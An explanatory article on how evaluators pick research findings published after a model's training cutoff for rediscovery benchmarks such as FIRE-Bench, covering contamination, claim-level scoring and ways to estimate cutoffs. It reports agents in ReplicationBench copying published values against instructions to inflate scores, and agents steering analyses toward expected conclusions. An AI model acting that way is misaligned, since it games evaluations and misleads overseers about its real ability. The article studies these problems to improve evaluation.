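# Choosing findings published after a model's training cutoff for rediscovery tests

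## What is a rediscovery test, and which dates matter?

A rediscovery test measures how well an AI agent does research by giving it a question that scientists have already answered. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can write and run programs, read the output and choose its next step. The evaluators give the agent the research question from a published study (the source paper) and hide the study's result (the held-out finding). The agent then designs an experiment, runs it and writes a conclusion, which the evaluators compare with the published one.

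Rediscovery tests are useful because the correct answer is already known. Checking whether an agent's new claim is true can take a laboratory or a panel of experts. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for testing agents on known results in *FIRE-Bench*. Their benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method) has 30 core tasks, nearly all from machine-learning papers about the behaviour of language models. They also ran ten tasks from computer vision and the study of neural networks.

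In a rediscovery test, the agent has to reach a conclusion about how something behaves and work out for itself which experiment would establish it. Two other kinds of test look similar. In a replication test, such as PaperBench, evaluators give the agent the paper itself, typically including the method and expected results, and the agent has to rebuild the experiments. Success shows that it can turn a written description into working code. In a metric-driven test, such as MLE-bench, the agent gets a machine-learning problem and a number to improve, such as a classifier's accuracy. Its score depends on that number, whether or not anyone learns why it improved.

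The same paper could be used for all three kinds of test. Suppose it shows that a language model answers questions less accurately when the relevant passage is in a certain part of a long input. For replication, the evaluators would specify the passages, the positions and the plot to produce. For a metric-driven test, they would tell the agent to raise the accuracy. For rediscovery, they would ask the agent how accuracy depends on position, and say nothing more about the method or the answer.

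### One task from start to finish

Wang and colleagues use *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu, Lin and colleagues studied how well language models use long inputs. Liu's team took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They mixed that passage with 9, 19 or 29 others that looked relevant but did not contain the answer. Then they moved the passage with the answer from the front of the input towards the back and recorded how often each model answered correctly.

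Models were most accurate when the useful passage came at the very beginning or end, and much less accurate when it came in the middle. In the worst case, with 20 or 30 documents, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it got with no documents.

To turn a paper into a task, Wang and colleagues first have a language model draft a tree of its contents. The broadest question is the root, narrower questions branch off it, and the individual experiments are the leaves. They pick a leaf that corresponds to a main figure or table, then give the agent the question one level above it. If the agent received the leaf itself, it would have a fully specified experiment, and the task would become replication.

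For this paper, the agent is given the question "How does model accuracy depend on the position of relevant information in the context?" The context is the input the model reads before answering. The agent is also told that the setting is question answering over several documents. Such instructions also include practical limits. For another task in the set, on whether models can correct their own mistakes, the instructions specify two OpenAI models to study, three datasets, a budget of 300 calls to each model and a measure of accuracy.

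Wang and colleagues withhold the experimental design and the published conclusion, so the agent must decide how many documents to use, which positions to compare, how many questions to ask at each position, and how large a difference must be to count. The reference answer is a U-shaped pattern in which accuracy is highest when the relevant document is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

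In one run that Wang and colleagues present, the agent tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on inputs of 20 documents, with 200 questions for each position of the useful document and 4,000 prompts in all. Accuracy was 53.4% when the useful document was among the first five, 42.7% around the middle and 45.1% among the last five. The agent concluded that early placement helps, that the middle is worst and that accuracy recovers slightly at the end. This matches the published curve, but the final rise was small, and by the agent's own calculation the gap between late and middle positions was not statistically significant. In another example, the agent reported that accuracy starts high and then drops, but missed the small recovery at the end. Wang and colleagues class that as a failure of analysis because the recovery was present in the results.

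Studying an old model helped the first agent, because the U-shape describes the models of 2023 and later ones behave somewhat differently. In *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), models generally did best with material near the end of the input. On long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. An agent that ran a sound experiment on such a model could therefore get a result that disagrees with the answer key.

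### How evaluators score the answer

Wang and colleagues compare the agent's conclusion with the paper's by splitting both into claims, which are single checkable assertions such as "accuracy is lowest in the middle". The reference claims come from the caption of the chosen figure or table and the sentences in the paper that describe it, and the agent's claims come from its final conclusion. They use a language model, gpt-5.2, to extract both sets of claims and then to judge whether each of the agent's claims follows from a reference claim.

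Three numbers come out of this. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the reference. Recall is the share of the reference claims that the agent found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. An agent therefore gains little by listing every conceivable conclusion, which would raise recall but sharply lower precision, or by making only one safe claim.

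Suppose the reference answer contains three claims: accuracy is high at the start, high at the end, and lowest in the middle. The agent's conclusion contains four claims.

| Claim in the agent's conclusion | Match in the reference? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is high when the answer comes first | Yes |
| Accuracy is lowest when the answer is in the middle | Yes |
| The last position is no better than the middle | No (contradicts it) |
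| The effect is largest for questions about people | No (not mentioned there) |

Two of the agent's four claims match, so precision is 0.50. The agent found two of the three reference claims, so recall is 0.67. F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / 1.17, or about 0.57, which is 57 on the 100-point scale that Wang and colleagues use. If the agent had noticed the recovery at the end of the input and reported it instead of the third claim, precision would be 0.75, recall 1.00 and F1 about 86. With so few claims, a single observation can change the score by almost 30 points. Real scores on this task also vary widely. OpenHands, an open-source agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 57.0 over three attempts with a standard deviation of 40.5.

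The fourth claim in the table might be true, but it still lowers the agent's precision because the judge compares claims with the source paper, not with the agent's data. Wang and colleagues found that this is uncommon. Plausible alternative conclusions made up between 4.5% and 10.9% of the unmatched claims, depending on the agent. Most of the others contradicted the paper or had nothing to do with the question.

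The automatic splitting of conclusions into claims is decent but imprecise. It reached an F1 of 0.89 when Wang and colleagues compared it with a human's split of the same conclusions. In one of their examples, from the run described above, the human extracted the claim that the last position shows a mild rebound, while the program produced a recommendation to put key content first. The comparison counted the two as a match, but the difference matters on this task because the rebound makes the curve U-shaped.

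### What a model has read, and until when

This scoring is valid only if the agent drew its conclusion from its experiment. The agent might instead have remembered it, and what a model can remember depends on how its developer trained it.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. In the process it learns grammar, facts and a good deal of the scientific literature. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on more selective material, such as sample conversations, ratings of its answers and problems with checkable solutions, to make it a useful assistant. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this sequence in its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text generated by other models as sources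 of training data. A research finding could enter the training data through any of these sources. Synthetic text is the least obvious, since a model that has learned a result can reproduce it in text used to train the next model.

A model has a cutoff because its developer has to gather and clean the text before training, and because the model stops learning when training ends. It can only guess about later events unless it can search the web. The stated cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists June 2026 as the model's training data cutoff and 1 September 2026 as its release date. It also lists June 2026 as the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable.

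### The dates on one timeline

Five dates determine whether a model could have read a finding in training. The first public date is the earliest day anyone could read, hear or download the finding in any form, including a preprint (a paper posted before a journal or conference accepts it), a talk or a code release. Formal publication comes later, often by months. The other three dates are the model's stated training cutoff, its release and the day of the test. The table lists all five for the worked example, as Wang and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's gpt-5, and for an invented finding that an evaluator might use with Claude Fable 5.1.

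| Date | "Lost in the Middle", tested with gpt-5 | Invented finding, tested with Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First public date | July 2023 | 20 August 2026 |
| Formal publication | 2024 | December 2026 |
| Stated cutoff | 30 September 2024 | June 2026 |
| Model release | August 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
| Test date | mostly August 2025 | November 2026 |

The finding comes before the cutoff in the middle column and after it in the right-hand column. The test depends on the order of these two dates. A model's release date is easier to find than its cutoff, but it can't replace the cutoff. Almost a year passed between gpt-5's stated cutoff and its release, so an evaluator who accepted only papers published after the release would discard all the usable findings in between.

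The formal publication date can make a finding look newer than it is. "Lost in the Middle" went online as a preprint in July 2023 and appeared in a journal about seven months later, so the journal date would make the finding look new for a model with a December 2023 cutoff. The test date also matters because it determines which version of a product the evaluators used. Wang and colleagues note that the default models behind commercial agents can change over time.

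These dates define the eligible window, the period from which evaluators can draw findings. It opens after the latest cutoff among the models in the test and closes on the day the evaluators close the task set. If *c* is that cutoff and *T* is the closing day, a finding with first public date *p* is eligible when *c* < *p* ≤ *T*. Evaluators need to use the latest cutoff because otherwise one model might have been trained on a finding that another had not, and comparing their scores would be unfair.

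For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff in June. If evaluators close the task set on 30 November 2026, they would have seven months of findings to test GPT-6 Astra alone. They would have five months to compare both models, assuming Claude Fable 5.1's cutoff is the end of June.

The window is there to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains the held-out finding or other material that reveals it. Training data that excludes the source paper can still be contaminated by a blog post about it, or by a later article that briefly summarizes the result. An early publication date does not prove contamination, since no developer trains on everything. Contamination also may not show up in the scores. Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage on papers from before the cutoff, though they had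 few tasks to compare.

"Lost in the Middle" is far too old to use in a rediscovery test now. It had been public for more than a year at gpt-5's cutoff, and all four models in Anthropic's current line-up, including Claude Fable 5.2, have cutoffs in June 2026, nearly three years after the preprint. In that time the finding became famous enough for other researchers to refer to it by name and restate it in a sentence, as *HELMET* does. The project page by Wang and colleagues gives the research question and the U-shaped answer together. A current model can be expected to have learned the result in training, so an agent built on it could write down the curve without running an experiment and get full marks under claim-level scoring. A test of research ability therefore has to start from findings that are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

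## Does having read a finding in training change the score?

A model can correctly answer a question about a finding from before its training cutoff by remembering the finding or by working it out. Both earn the same score, although only working it out is research. Evaluators can't remove the effect of memory from a score afterwards, so they prevent it by choosing findings published after the cutoff.

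Let *r* be the probability that the model recalls a finding. When it doesn't recall the finding, let *s* be the probability that it reaches it through its own experiments. The model then passes with probability

P = r + (1 − r)s

Suppose a model recalls 40% of findings and derives 20% of the rest, so *r* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2. It passes with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. The evaluator sees only the 0.52, which models with very different values of *r* and *s* could also produce.

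| Recalls (*r*) | Derives the rest (*s*) | Passes (*P*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |

The model in the last row can't do the research at all, while the one in the first row succeeds about half the time. Adding more old tasks would make the 0.52 more precise but wouldn't separate its parts.

Recall raises the score by *r*(1 − *s*), so it raises weaker models' scores most. With *r* = 0.4, a model with *s* = 0.2 gains 32 points and one with *s* = 0.8 gains 8. Recall can also reverse a ranking. A model with *s* = 0.45 and no memory of the findings would score 0.45 and rank below the model with *s* = 0.2, which would score 0.52 despite having less than half the ability.

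When the model can't have read the findings, *r* is zero and the score equals *s*, though *s* still includes answers the model could guess from general knowledge. Telling the model to ignore what it remembers is a weaker remedy because nobody can check whether it does.

In principle, an evaluator could use both old and new findings to estimate recall (*r*). If the model passes 52% of the old tasks and 20% of the new ones, then *r* = (0.52 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.4. This calculation requires the old and new findings to be equally hard to derive. Several teams have compared scores this way, and all had trouble with that requirement.

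### Remembering part of a finding

The formula treats recall as all or nothing, but a model may recall the researchers' method without recalling the result. This makes the model's own research easier and raises *s*.

One of Wang and colleagues' tasks shows how much having read a finding could matter. The agent has to find out whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for certain racial groups. In the source paper, the researchers first removed every sign of race from the clinical notes. They then added one race label at a time to otherwise identical notes and compared the predictions. All four agents tested skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained clues about the patient. Two scored zero on all three attempts, and none averaged more than 34.2 out of 100. An agent that remembered only that the signs of race had to be removed first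 would have avoided this mistake. It would still have run a real experiment and reported it honestly, but it would have taken the hardest idea from the paper.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the agents' errors to planning the research and drawing the conclusion, and fewer to writing or running the code. Remembering a paper helps most with planning and drawing the conclusion, where the agents did worst.

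The *ReproBAIT* test (2026) found signs of partial recall when coding agents rebuilt published AI tools for biology, sometimes from the full paper and sometimes from the abstract alone. A language model searched the transcripts of 72 attempts for implementation details missing from the supplied material. It found clear evidence of recall in 7 attempts and suggestive evidence in 17 more. Of those 24 attempts, 17 involved PMPNN, the oldest and most widely replicated of the three tools, while the other two accounted for 4 and 3. Copied code was rarer. In the group of attempts with the most overlap, an average of 6.3% of the code matched the original. Building a tool from a description is closer to replication than to rediscovery, but the high share of recall involving PMPNN suggests that how well known a finding is matters as well as its date.

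### Does having to run the experiment protect the test?

Wang and colleagues argue that the form of the test limits contamination, regardless of when the source paper was published. They reason that an agent that has read the paper must still write working code, run it and draw its conclusion from the output.

The reply is sound if the scoring requires evidence from the run. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) is such a test, built from 52 problems in the records of real laboratories, mostly outside machine learning. The agent designs experiments, and a second agent with access to the laboratory's records returns the readings. The first agent earns some marks for the correct answer and others for reaching it from evidence collected during the run, and it scores zero overall if it misses full credit on any core item. Without a budget for experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash passed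 none of the tasks. Wan and Zhu also found that an agent's conclusion changes with the true state of the laboratory it measures, which suggests that the agents used their readings rather than reciting a remembered answer.

The claim-level scoring described above has no such requirement, so a remembered conclusion can earn full marks however poor the experiment behind it.

Some agents copy a published result instead of calculating it when they can. *ReplicationBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce results from astrophysics papers whose key values the evaluators have masked. When the values were left unmasked, some agents scored at least 15–20% higher because they copied them from the paper, against their instructions. They often did so after several failed attempts at the calculation. An agent could use a value it remembers from training in the same way, and evaluators can't mask that value.

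The *ReplicationBench* evaluators estimated how often such a value is available by taking away the tools for running code and making the models guess every answer. The models got fewer than 9% right, and GPT-5 got about 2%. The rate in a rediscovery test could be higher, because a directional finding, such as "accuracy is lowest in the middle", is probably easier to remember than the specific calculated results in *ReplicationBench*.

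*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) uses a similar check. The model receives a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and states the size of the effect. If its answer falls within 0.05 standard deviations of the published value, the study counts as possibly contaminated. The main results were largely robust to this check. But the check can't distinguish memory from a good guess, and it would miss a model that remembered only the direction of the effect.

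### How a remembered conclusion can steer an analysis

An agent's memory can also determine its conclusion even when it runs every experiment properly. Most datasets allow more than one reasonable analysis, so an agent that expects a certain answer may keep trying analyses until one produces it.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested agents on four disputed questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology. For each question, they gave agents the same data but opposite beliefs, each stated in a short paragraph. For example, one agent might believe that immigration strengthens support for the welfare state, and another that immigration weakens it. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

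The conclusions followed the beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the one an earlier study found between human researchers with opposing views. Of the 160 reports, 137 passed a review for major errors in method. The gap shrank but persisted after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare.

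In the logs, the two groups' first-round results are nearly identical. The results diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose a final model to report. Two agents, one from each group, saw essentially the same negative estimates. One took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other suspected that some other difference between countries was distorting the comparison (a confound) and added controls.

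A remembered finding could influence an agent the way a stated belief does. Miao and colleagues put the beliefs in the agents' instructions, where they probably had more influence than a half-remembered paper would. So their experiment shows how memory could steer an analysis but doesn't measure how strongly it does.

The "Lost in the Middle" task gives an agent many chances to steer toward a result it remembers. In the run described earlier, the recovery near the end of the input was too small to be statistically significant. An agent that remembers the U-shape has a reason to report a recovery anyway, or to test more questions until one appears. An agent that doesn't remember it might dismiss the same numbers as noise. In the scoring example above, the claim of a recovery was worth almost 30 points.

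Remembering the source paper helps an agent's score even more when a sound experiment disagrees with the paper, as can happen when the agent studies a newer model. An agent that ignored its data and repeated the remembered curve would still match the answer key.

Steering should matter least when the effect is large, the analysis is simple and the agent has few choices to make. Rediscovery tests are designed to leave those choices to the agent, so Wang and colleagues' reply is weakest for the open-ended tasks that best test research ability.

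### Scores before and after the cutoff

Wang and colleagues also checked whether memory affected their scores. They ran four agents three times on each of the 30 core tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest average F1, at 46.7 with Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's Codex averaged 41.9 with gpt-5. OpenHands averaged 37.9 with gpt-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini.

They also compared papers from before and after the cutoff for the two versions of OpenHands, using cutoffs of 1 June 2024 for o4-mini and 30 September 2024 for gpt-5. Since the older papers might have been easier, they first sorted the tasks by difficulty. Each task got 1 to 3 points for each of three things, which were the complexity of its design, the number of confounds to control and the complexity of its analysis. Tasks with a total of 3 or 4 points are easy, those with 5 or 6 are medium, and those with 7 to 9 are hard.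 For example, "Lost in the Middle" has 3 points and the task on racial bias has 8.

| Model and difficulty | F1 before cutoff (tasks) | F1 after cutoff (tasks) | Before minus after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, easy | 58.9 ± 1.9 (2) | 42.1 ± 21.4 (5) | +16.8 |
| o4-mini, medium | 31.9 ± 9.0 (5) | 33.6 ± 16.8 (8) | −1.7 |
| o4-mini, hard | 15.4 ± 4.6 (2) | 24.8 ± 8.8 (8) | −9.4 |
| gpt-5, easy | 62.3 ± 17.3 (6) | 61.6 ± 0.0 (1) | +0.7 |
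| gpt-5, medium | 44.5 ± 15.1 (7) | 23.1 ± 23.8 (6) | +21.4 |
| gpt-5, hard | 22.6 ± 14.8 (5) | 31.0 ± 4.4 (5) | −8.4 |

On average, gpt-5 scores about 15 points higher on the 18 earlier tasks than on the 12 later ones, but 6 of the earlier tasks were easy, compared with 1 of the later ones. Calculating the gap separately at each of the three difficulty levels, then weighting the gaps by the number of tasks at each level, reduces the advantage to about 7 points.

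Three of the six gaps favour earlier papers and three favour later ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that papers from before the cutoff have no consistent advantage, which fairly describes the table. But the groups are so small that there could be a large effect the table doesn't show.

The biggest gap is for gpt-5 on medium tasks, 44.5 before the cutoff and 23.1 after. How far the gap can be trusted depends on what the ± figures measure, which is almost certainly the spread of scores across tasks. They can't measure the variation between attempts, because the group with a single task has ± 0.0, while the agent's score on the only easy task where it averaged 61.6 varied by ± 33.6 over three attempts.

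If they are the spread across tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(15.1² / 7 + 23.8² / 6) ≈ 11.3

The 21.4-point gap has an approximate 95% interval of −1 to 43 points, which is 1.96 standard errors (about 22 points) on either side. A method that allows for the small number of tasks gives a wider interval, from about −4 to 47.

These data are therefore consistent with both no effect and a very large one. If F1 is used in the formula as the probability of passing, a 21-point gap would mean that the model recalled roughly 28% of the earlier findings, and the top of the narrower interval would mean roughly 56%.

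The gap also depends on which tasks are included. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the ten extra tasks on computer vision and neural networks, the medium-difficulty gap for gpt-5 shrank from 21.4 to 6.9 points, and the overall pattern stayed mixed. They call the analysis coarse and say it suggests, but does not prove, that there is no strong signal.

### A larger comparison, without experiments

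Far more papers are available if the models don't have to run anything. In *Reconstruction* (August 2026), Chen, Fei and colleagues tested whether models could work out a paper's main idea from the earlier works it cited. For each paper, a model received the titles and abstracts of those works, with anonymous labels, and proposed five ideas. Another language model then judged whether each idea matched the paper's real title and abstract.

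The test covers 643 papers. Of these, 120 are machine-learning papers from a 2026 conference, and the rest come from *Nature* journals in astronomy, chemistry, materials, medicine and physics. Seven models working alone averaged between 5.9% and 13.3% matching ideas. A multi-agent pipeline reached 36.0%. In it, the four strongest models proposed ideas and reviewed one another's, and a tournament selected the best five of 20.

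Chen and colleagues split the papers at 22 March 2026, the latest cutoff among the seven models. That date is an estimate based on one model's release date. The 407 papers public by then had higher match rates than the 236 that came later. The average difference was 2.7 percentage points for single models and 8.5 for the pipeline, which had a match rate of 39.6% on the earlier papers and 31.1% on the later ones.

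Chen and colleagues don't attribute these differences to memory, mainly because the two groups contain different papers, from a different mix of fields and years. The comparison therefore can't show how a model's score on one paper would change if it had read that paper. They also point out that a paper dated before the cutoff may not have been in the training data. Even if it was, the model could have reached a similar idea by reasoning about the reading list.

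Memory of the papers can explain very little of the gap for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini scored 2.0 points higher on the earlier group, not far below the average gap, but its training cutoff was January 2025, so at least 374 of the 407 earlier papers came out too late for it to have read them in training. When Chen and colleagues split the papers at Gemini's own cutoff, the gap fell to 0.6 points, although only 33 papers were then on the early side. The 407 earlier papers may have been easier to reconstruct, or closer to the research that the model knew.

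The gap also varied by field. For the pipeline, it was 15.7 points in chemistry, 4.6 in machine learning and zero in medicine. But in machine learning, five of the seven single models did slightly better on the later papers. A gap averaged over all the sciences is therefore a poor guide to the gap in machine learning, the subject of most rediscovery tests.

### Two more comparisons with no clear drop

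Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the machine-learning literature on a topic up to a certain month and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue next. A forecast succeeded if at least one idea matched a paper from roughly the following three months. To check for contamination, they compared GPT-4.1's forecasts for periods it might have read about in training with its forecasts for later ones. Its forecasts succeeded 74.4% of the time for the earlier periods and 72.8% for the later ones, a difference of 1.6 points (95% interval −5.3 to 8.5).

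This interval is much narrower than the one for gpt-5 on medium tasks, but Li and colleagues say that it can't set a limit on the effect of contamination. The periods differ in how many papers the model could consult and how many later papers could match a forecast. They may also differ in topic difficulty. The interval accounts for chance variation between the periods but not for these differences.

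*AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of research ideas, includes two checks. One compares scores with the time between a model's cutoff and the date of each source paper, and finds practically no relationship. The other prompts the models to recite the papers. Their text barely overlapped with the originals, and 91% of models responded that they did not know the paper. Both results are expected, because nearly all the papers came out after the cutoffs of nearly all the models. They suggest that selection by date worked, but they provide little evidence of what would have happened if the models had been trained on the papers. A recitation test would also miss a model that had learned a result but could not reproduce its wording.

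### How the wording of a question can hide the drop

Even a comparison with many papers and closely matched difficulty could miss contamination, because the result depends on how the evaluator asks the question. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Test of Time* by writing two kinds of question about the same mathematics and physics papers.

For the first kind, a language model turned theorems from the papers into 1,643 problems, each of which had a definite answer and took more than five steps of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues gave the problems to eight models and compared each model's accuracy on papers from before and after its cutoff. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher after the cutoff on average, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.8.

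For the second kind, they removed important terms from the papers' abstracts and asked the models to fill in the blanks. This time accuracy fell, by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on 400 of the papers, and by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three other models on a related set of mathematics papers.

Models had previously done worse on programming problems published after their training cutoffs, but the clear drop also disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions. On questions about news events, rewording reduced the drop for two models and turned it into a rise for a third.

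These comparisons can't confirm that a model had read a particular paper, so Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and chose 40 papers that were certainly in that data. They wrote both kinds of question about each paper. Then they searched a sample of 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a given answer.

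For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper was the most influential document 77.5% of the time and always among the top three. For the problems written by a language model, it came first only 17.5% of the time and was in the top three 25% of the time. A training paper's influence can therefore depend heavily on the form of the question about it. The experiment doesn't measure a drop in scores, because OLMo 2 was trained on all 40 papers.

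The absence of a drop in score has two possible explanations. The model may have stored the finding but failed to recall it from the new wording, in which case a different prompt might work. Or the finding may be of little use for a problem that needs several further steps, in which case the score is a reasonable measure of reasoning even though the model has read the paper. An evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from the absence of a drop alone.

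Rediscovery tasks fall between the two kinds of question. The evaluator rewrites the paper's question, which should make its wording less familiar to the model. But the reference answer is usually the paper's main point, which is the part most likely to appear repeatedly in the training data, through abstracts, blog posts and later articles. The results from mathematics and physics may therefore understate how much memory helps in a rediscovery test.

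### What a missing drop can and cannot show

If the earlier and later tasks are equally hard, finding no drop in scores after the cutoff is useful evidence about the average effect of memory on that set of tasks. The top of the confidence interval for the drop is then the largest plausible effect. If scores vary by about 20 points across tasks, as they do in several of the groups above, an evaluator needs about 31 tasks on each side of the cutoff for an interval of ±10 points, but Wang and colleagues had 30 core tasks in total.

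If the earlier and later tasks are not equally hard, memory can greatly raise the score on earlier findings without the score dropping on later ones. Suppose a model recalls 40% of the earlier findings and derives 20% of the rest, for a score of 52%. If the later findings are easier and it can derive 52% of them, it gets the same score without remembering any.

A model can also recall a few famous papers completely without raising its average score much. If a model with *s* = 0.2 knows the answers to 3 of 30 tasks and recalls none of the other answers, its expected score rises by only 8 points. Few of the comparisons above could detect that rise, even though the results on those three tasks would not measure the model's research ability.

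The absence of a drop in the score also doesn't show that the findings were absent from the training data, or that another wording or a newer model would give the same result. An evaluator who reuses old findings because one comparison found no drop is assuming all of this. For findings published after the cutoff, *r* is zero and doesn't need to be estimated, as long as the evaluator has the right cutoff date.

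## How sure can an evaluator be of a model's cutoff?

Evaluators who select findings by publication date depend on the model's training cutoff, which only the developer can fully check. Developers report cutoffs in different ways, and some don't report them at all.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's dates for the end of a model's training data and the end of its reliable knowledge are the same for Claude Fable 5.1, but they can be months apart. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge up to February 2025, while Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data.

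A rediscovery test needs the later of the two cutoff dates. The comparison table on the Fable 5.1 page shows only reliable-knowledge dates, so an evaluator who copied Haiku 4.5's date from it would accept five months of findings that the model may have read. Anthropic's *Models overview* refers readers to a separate site, the Transparency Hub, for both dates.

Anthropic gives only the month of a model's cutoff, so "June 2026" could mean the first day of June or the last. Chen and colleagues read such a date as the last day of the month, which is the safer choice. OpenAI gives an exact day for GPT-6 Astra but calls it the "knowledge cutoff", which could mean the day all the training data ends or the day the model's reliable knowledge ends.

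For some models, evaluators can't find a cutoff date. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes a system that reads AI papers and proposes hypotheses, which Choi then compares with later papers. Choi could not find a cutoff for the model that writes the hypotheses, GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Chen and colleagues had to estimate the cutoffs of four of their seven models, the ones from DeepSeek, Qwen, Zhipu and Moonshot.

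### Why one date misdescribes a training set

Because of how developers build training sets, a single cutoff date does not exactly separate the material a model was trained on from the material it wasn't.

Developers usually start building training data with copies of the public web, many of them from Common Crawl, which regularly releases large collections of web pages. A new collection also contains old text. A site may have copied a Wikipedia article in 2019 and never updated it, so a crawl from 2023 picks up the 2019 version. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found substantial amounts of such old text in new crawls.

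Developers then remove duplicates, but the training set can still end up with more old text than new. Suppose an article changes by one sentence a month and other sites copy it at different times. A filter that removes only identical documents keeps every version, while one that also removes similar documents might keep a single version, which may not be the latest.

Training data also covers the last months before the cutoff thinly. A finding published a year earlier has had time to appear in blog posts, talks and later papers, while one from the final month may appear only in the original paper. The model has fewer chances to learn the newer finding, which probably explains much of the gap between Haiku 4.5's two dates.

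After pretraining, the developer may add newer material, either by continuing pretraining on a smaller, more recent collection or by using recent text in post-training. This material may cover only a few subjects. For example, if a developer used new machine-learning papers to write difficult practice problems, the training data could include material from papers published in months for which it contains almost no news. Anthropic's model pages don't give separate dates for pretraining and post-training.

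### Measuring a cutoff from predicted text

Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" and defined it separately for each source of text. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, for example, is the date of the Wikipedia version that best matches what the model learned.

To find it, they collected a copy of each of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They also collected 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. They then measured how well each model predicted the opening of every text, using perplexity:

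perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts the text better. For each month, Cheng and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

For three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, the Wikipedia curve was lowest around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. For RedPajamas it was lowest in 2019, although the developers had included a March 2023 copy. FalconRW's training data came from crawls up to February 2023 and excluded Wikipedia's own site, so the model had learned Wikipedia text from copies on other sites. Its curve was lowest around January 2020.

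The RedPajamas result shows why an effective cutoff can be an unsafe boundary for a rediscovery test. The training data included the 2023 text along with many older versions. An evaluator who accepted everything after 2019 would include more than three years of material the model could have read.

Research papers are also more like news articles than Wikipedia pages, because a new paper usually adds to the literature rather than replacing an older version. On the *New York Times* articles, perplexity rose in early 2020, about when the Pile's crawls ended. The large mismatches that Cheng and colleagues found on Wikipedia may therefore be weak evidence about papers.

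The method requires the probabilities a model assigns to a supplied text, so it is mostly limited to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The low point of the curve is also often broad, so Cheng and colleagues advise reading it as a range of dates.

### Measuring a cutoff from answers about the news

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used a method that needs only the model's answers. The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They kept 1,713 questions, or about seven a week, whose answers would have been hard to predict, such as the date an actor died.

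Each model had to answer briefly or write that it didn't know. Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matched the correct answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Pęzik and colleagues then put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to find changepoints, the dates at which the average score shifts. In its usual form for this task, PELT chooses the changepoints that minimize

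Σ (score − average score of its period)² + β × number of changepoints

The first part is smaller when the scores within each period are similar. The penalty β stops the algorithm from adding a changepoint for every random fluctuation.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected changepoints | Questions declined after the last changepoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
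| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the detected cutoff is ten months earlier than the stated one. When Pęzik and colleagues asked the model for its cutoff, it gave September 2021, two years before the detected one. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year before its stated cutoff. A model can't look up when its training data ended, so it has to answer from text it has learned. GPT-OSS-120B may have picked up its answer from text about OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, which had a September 2021 cutoff.

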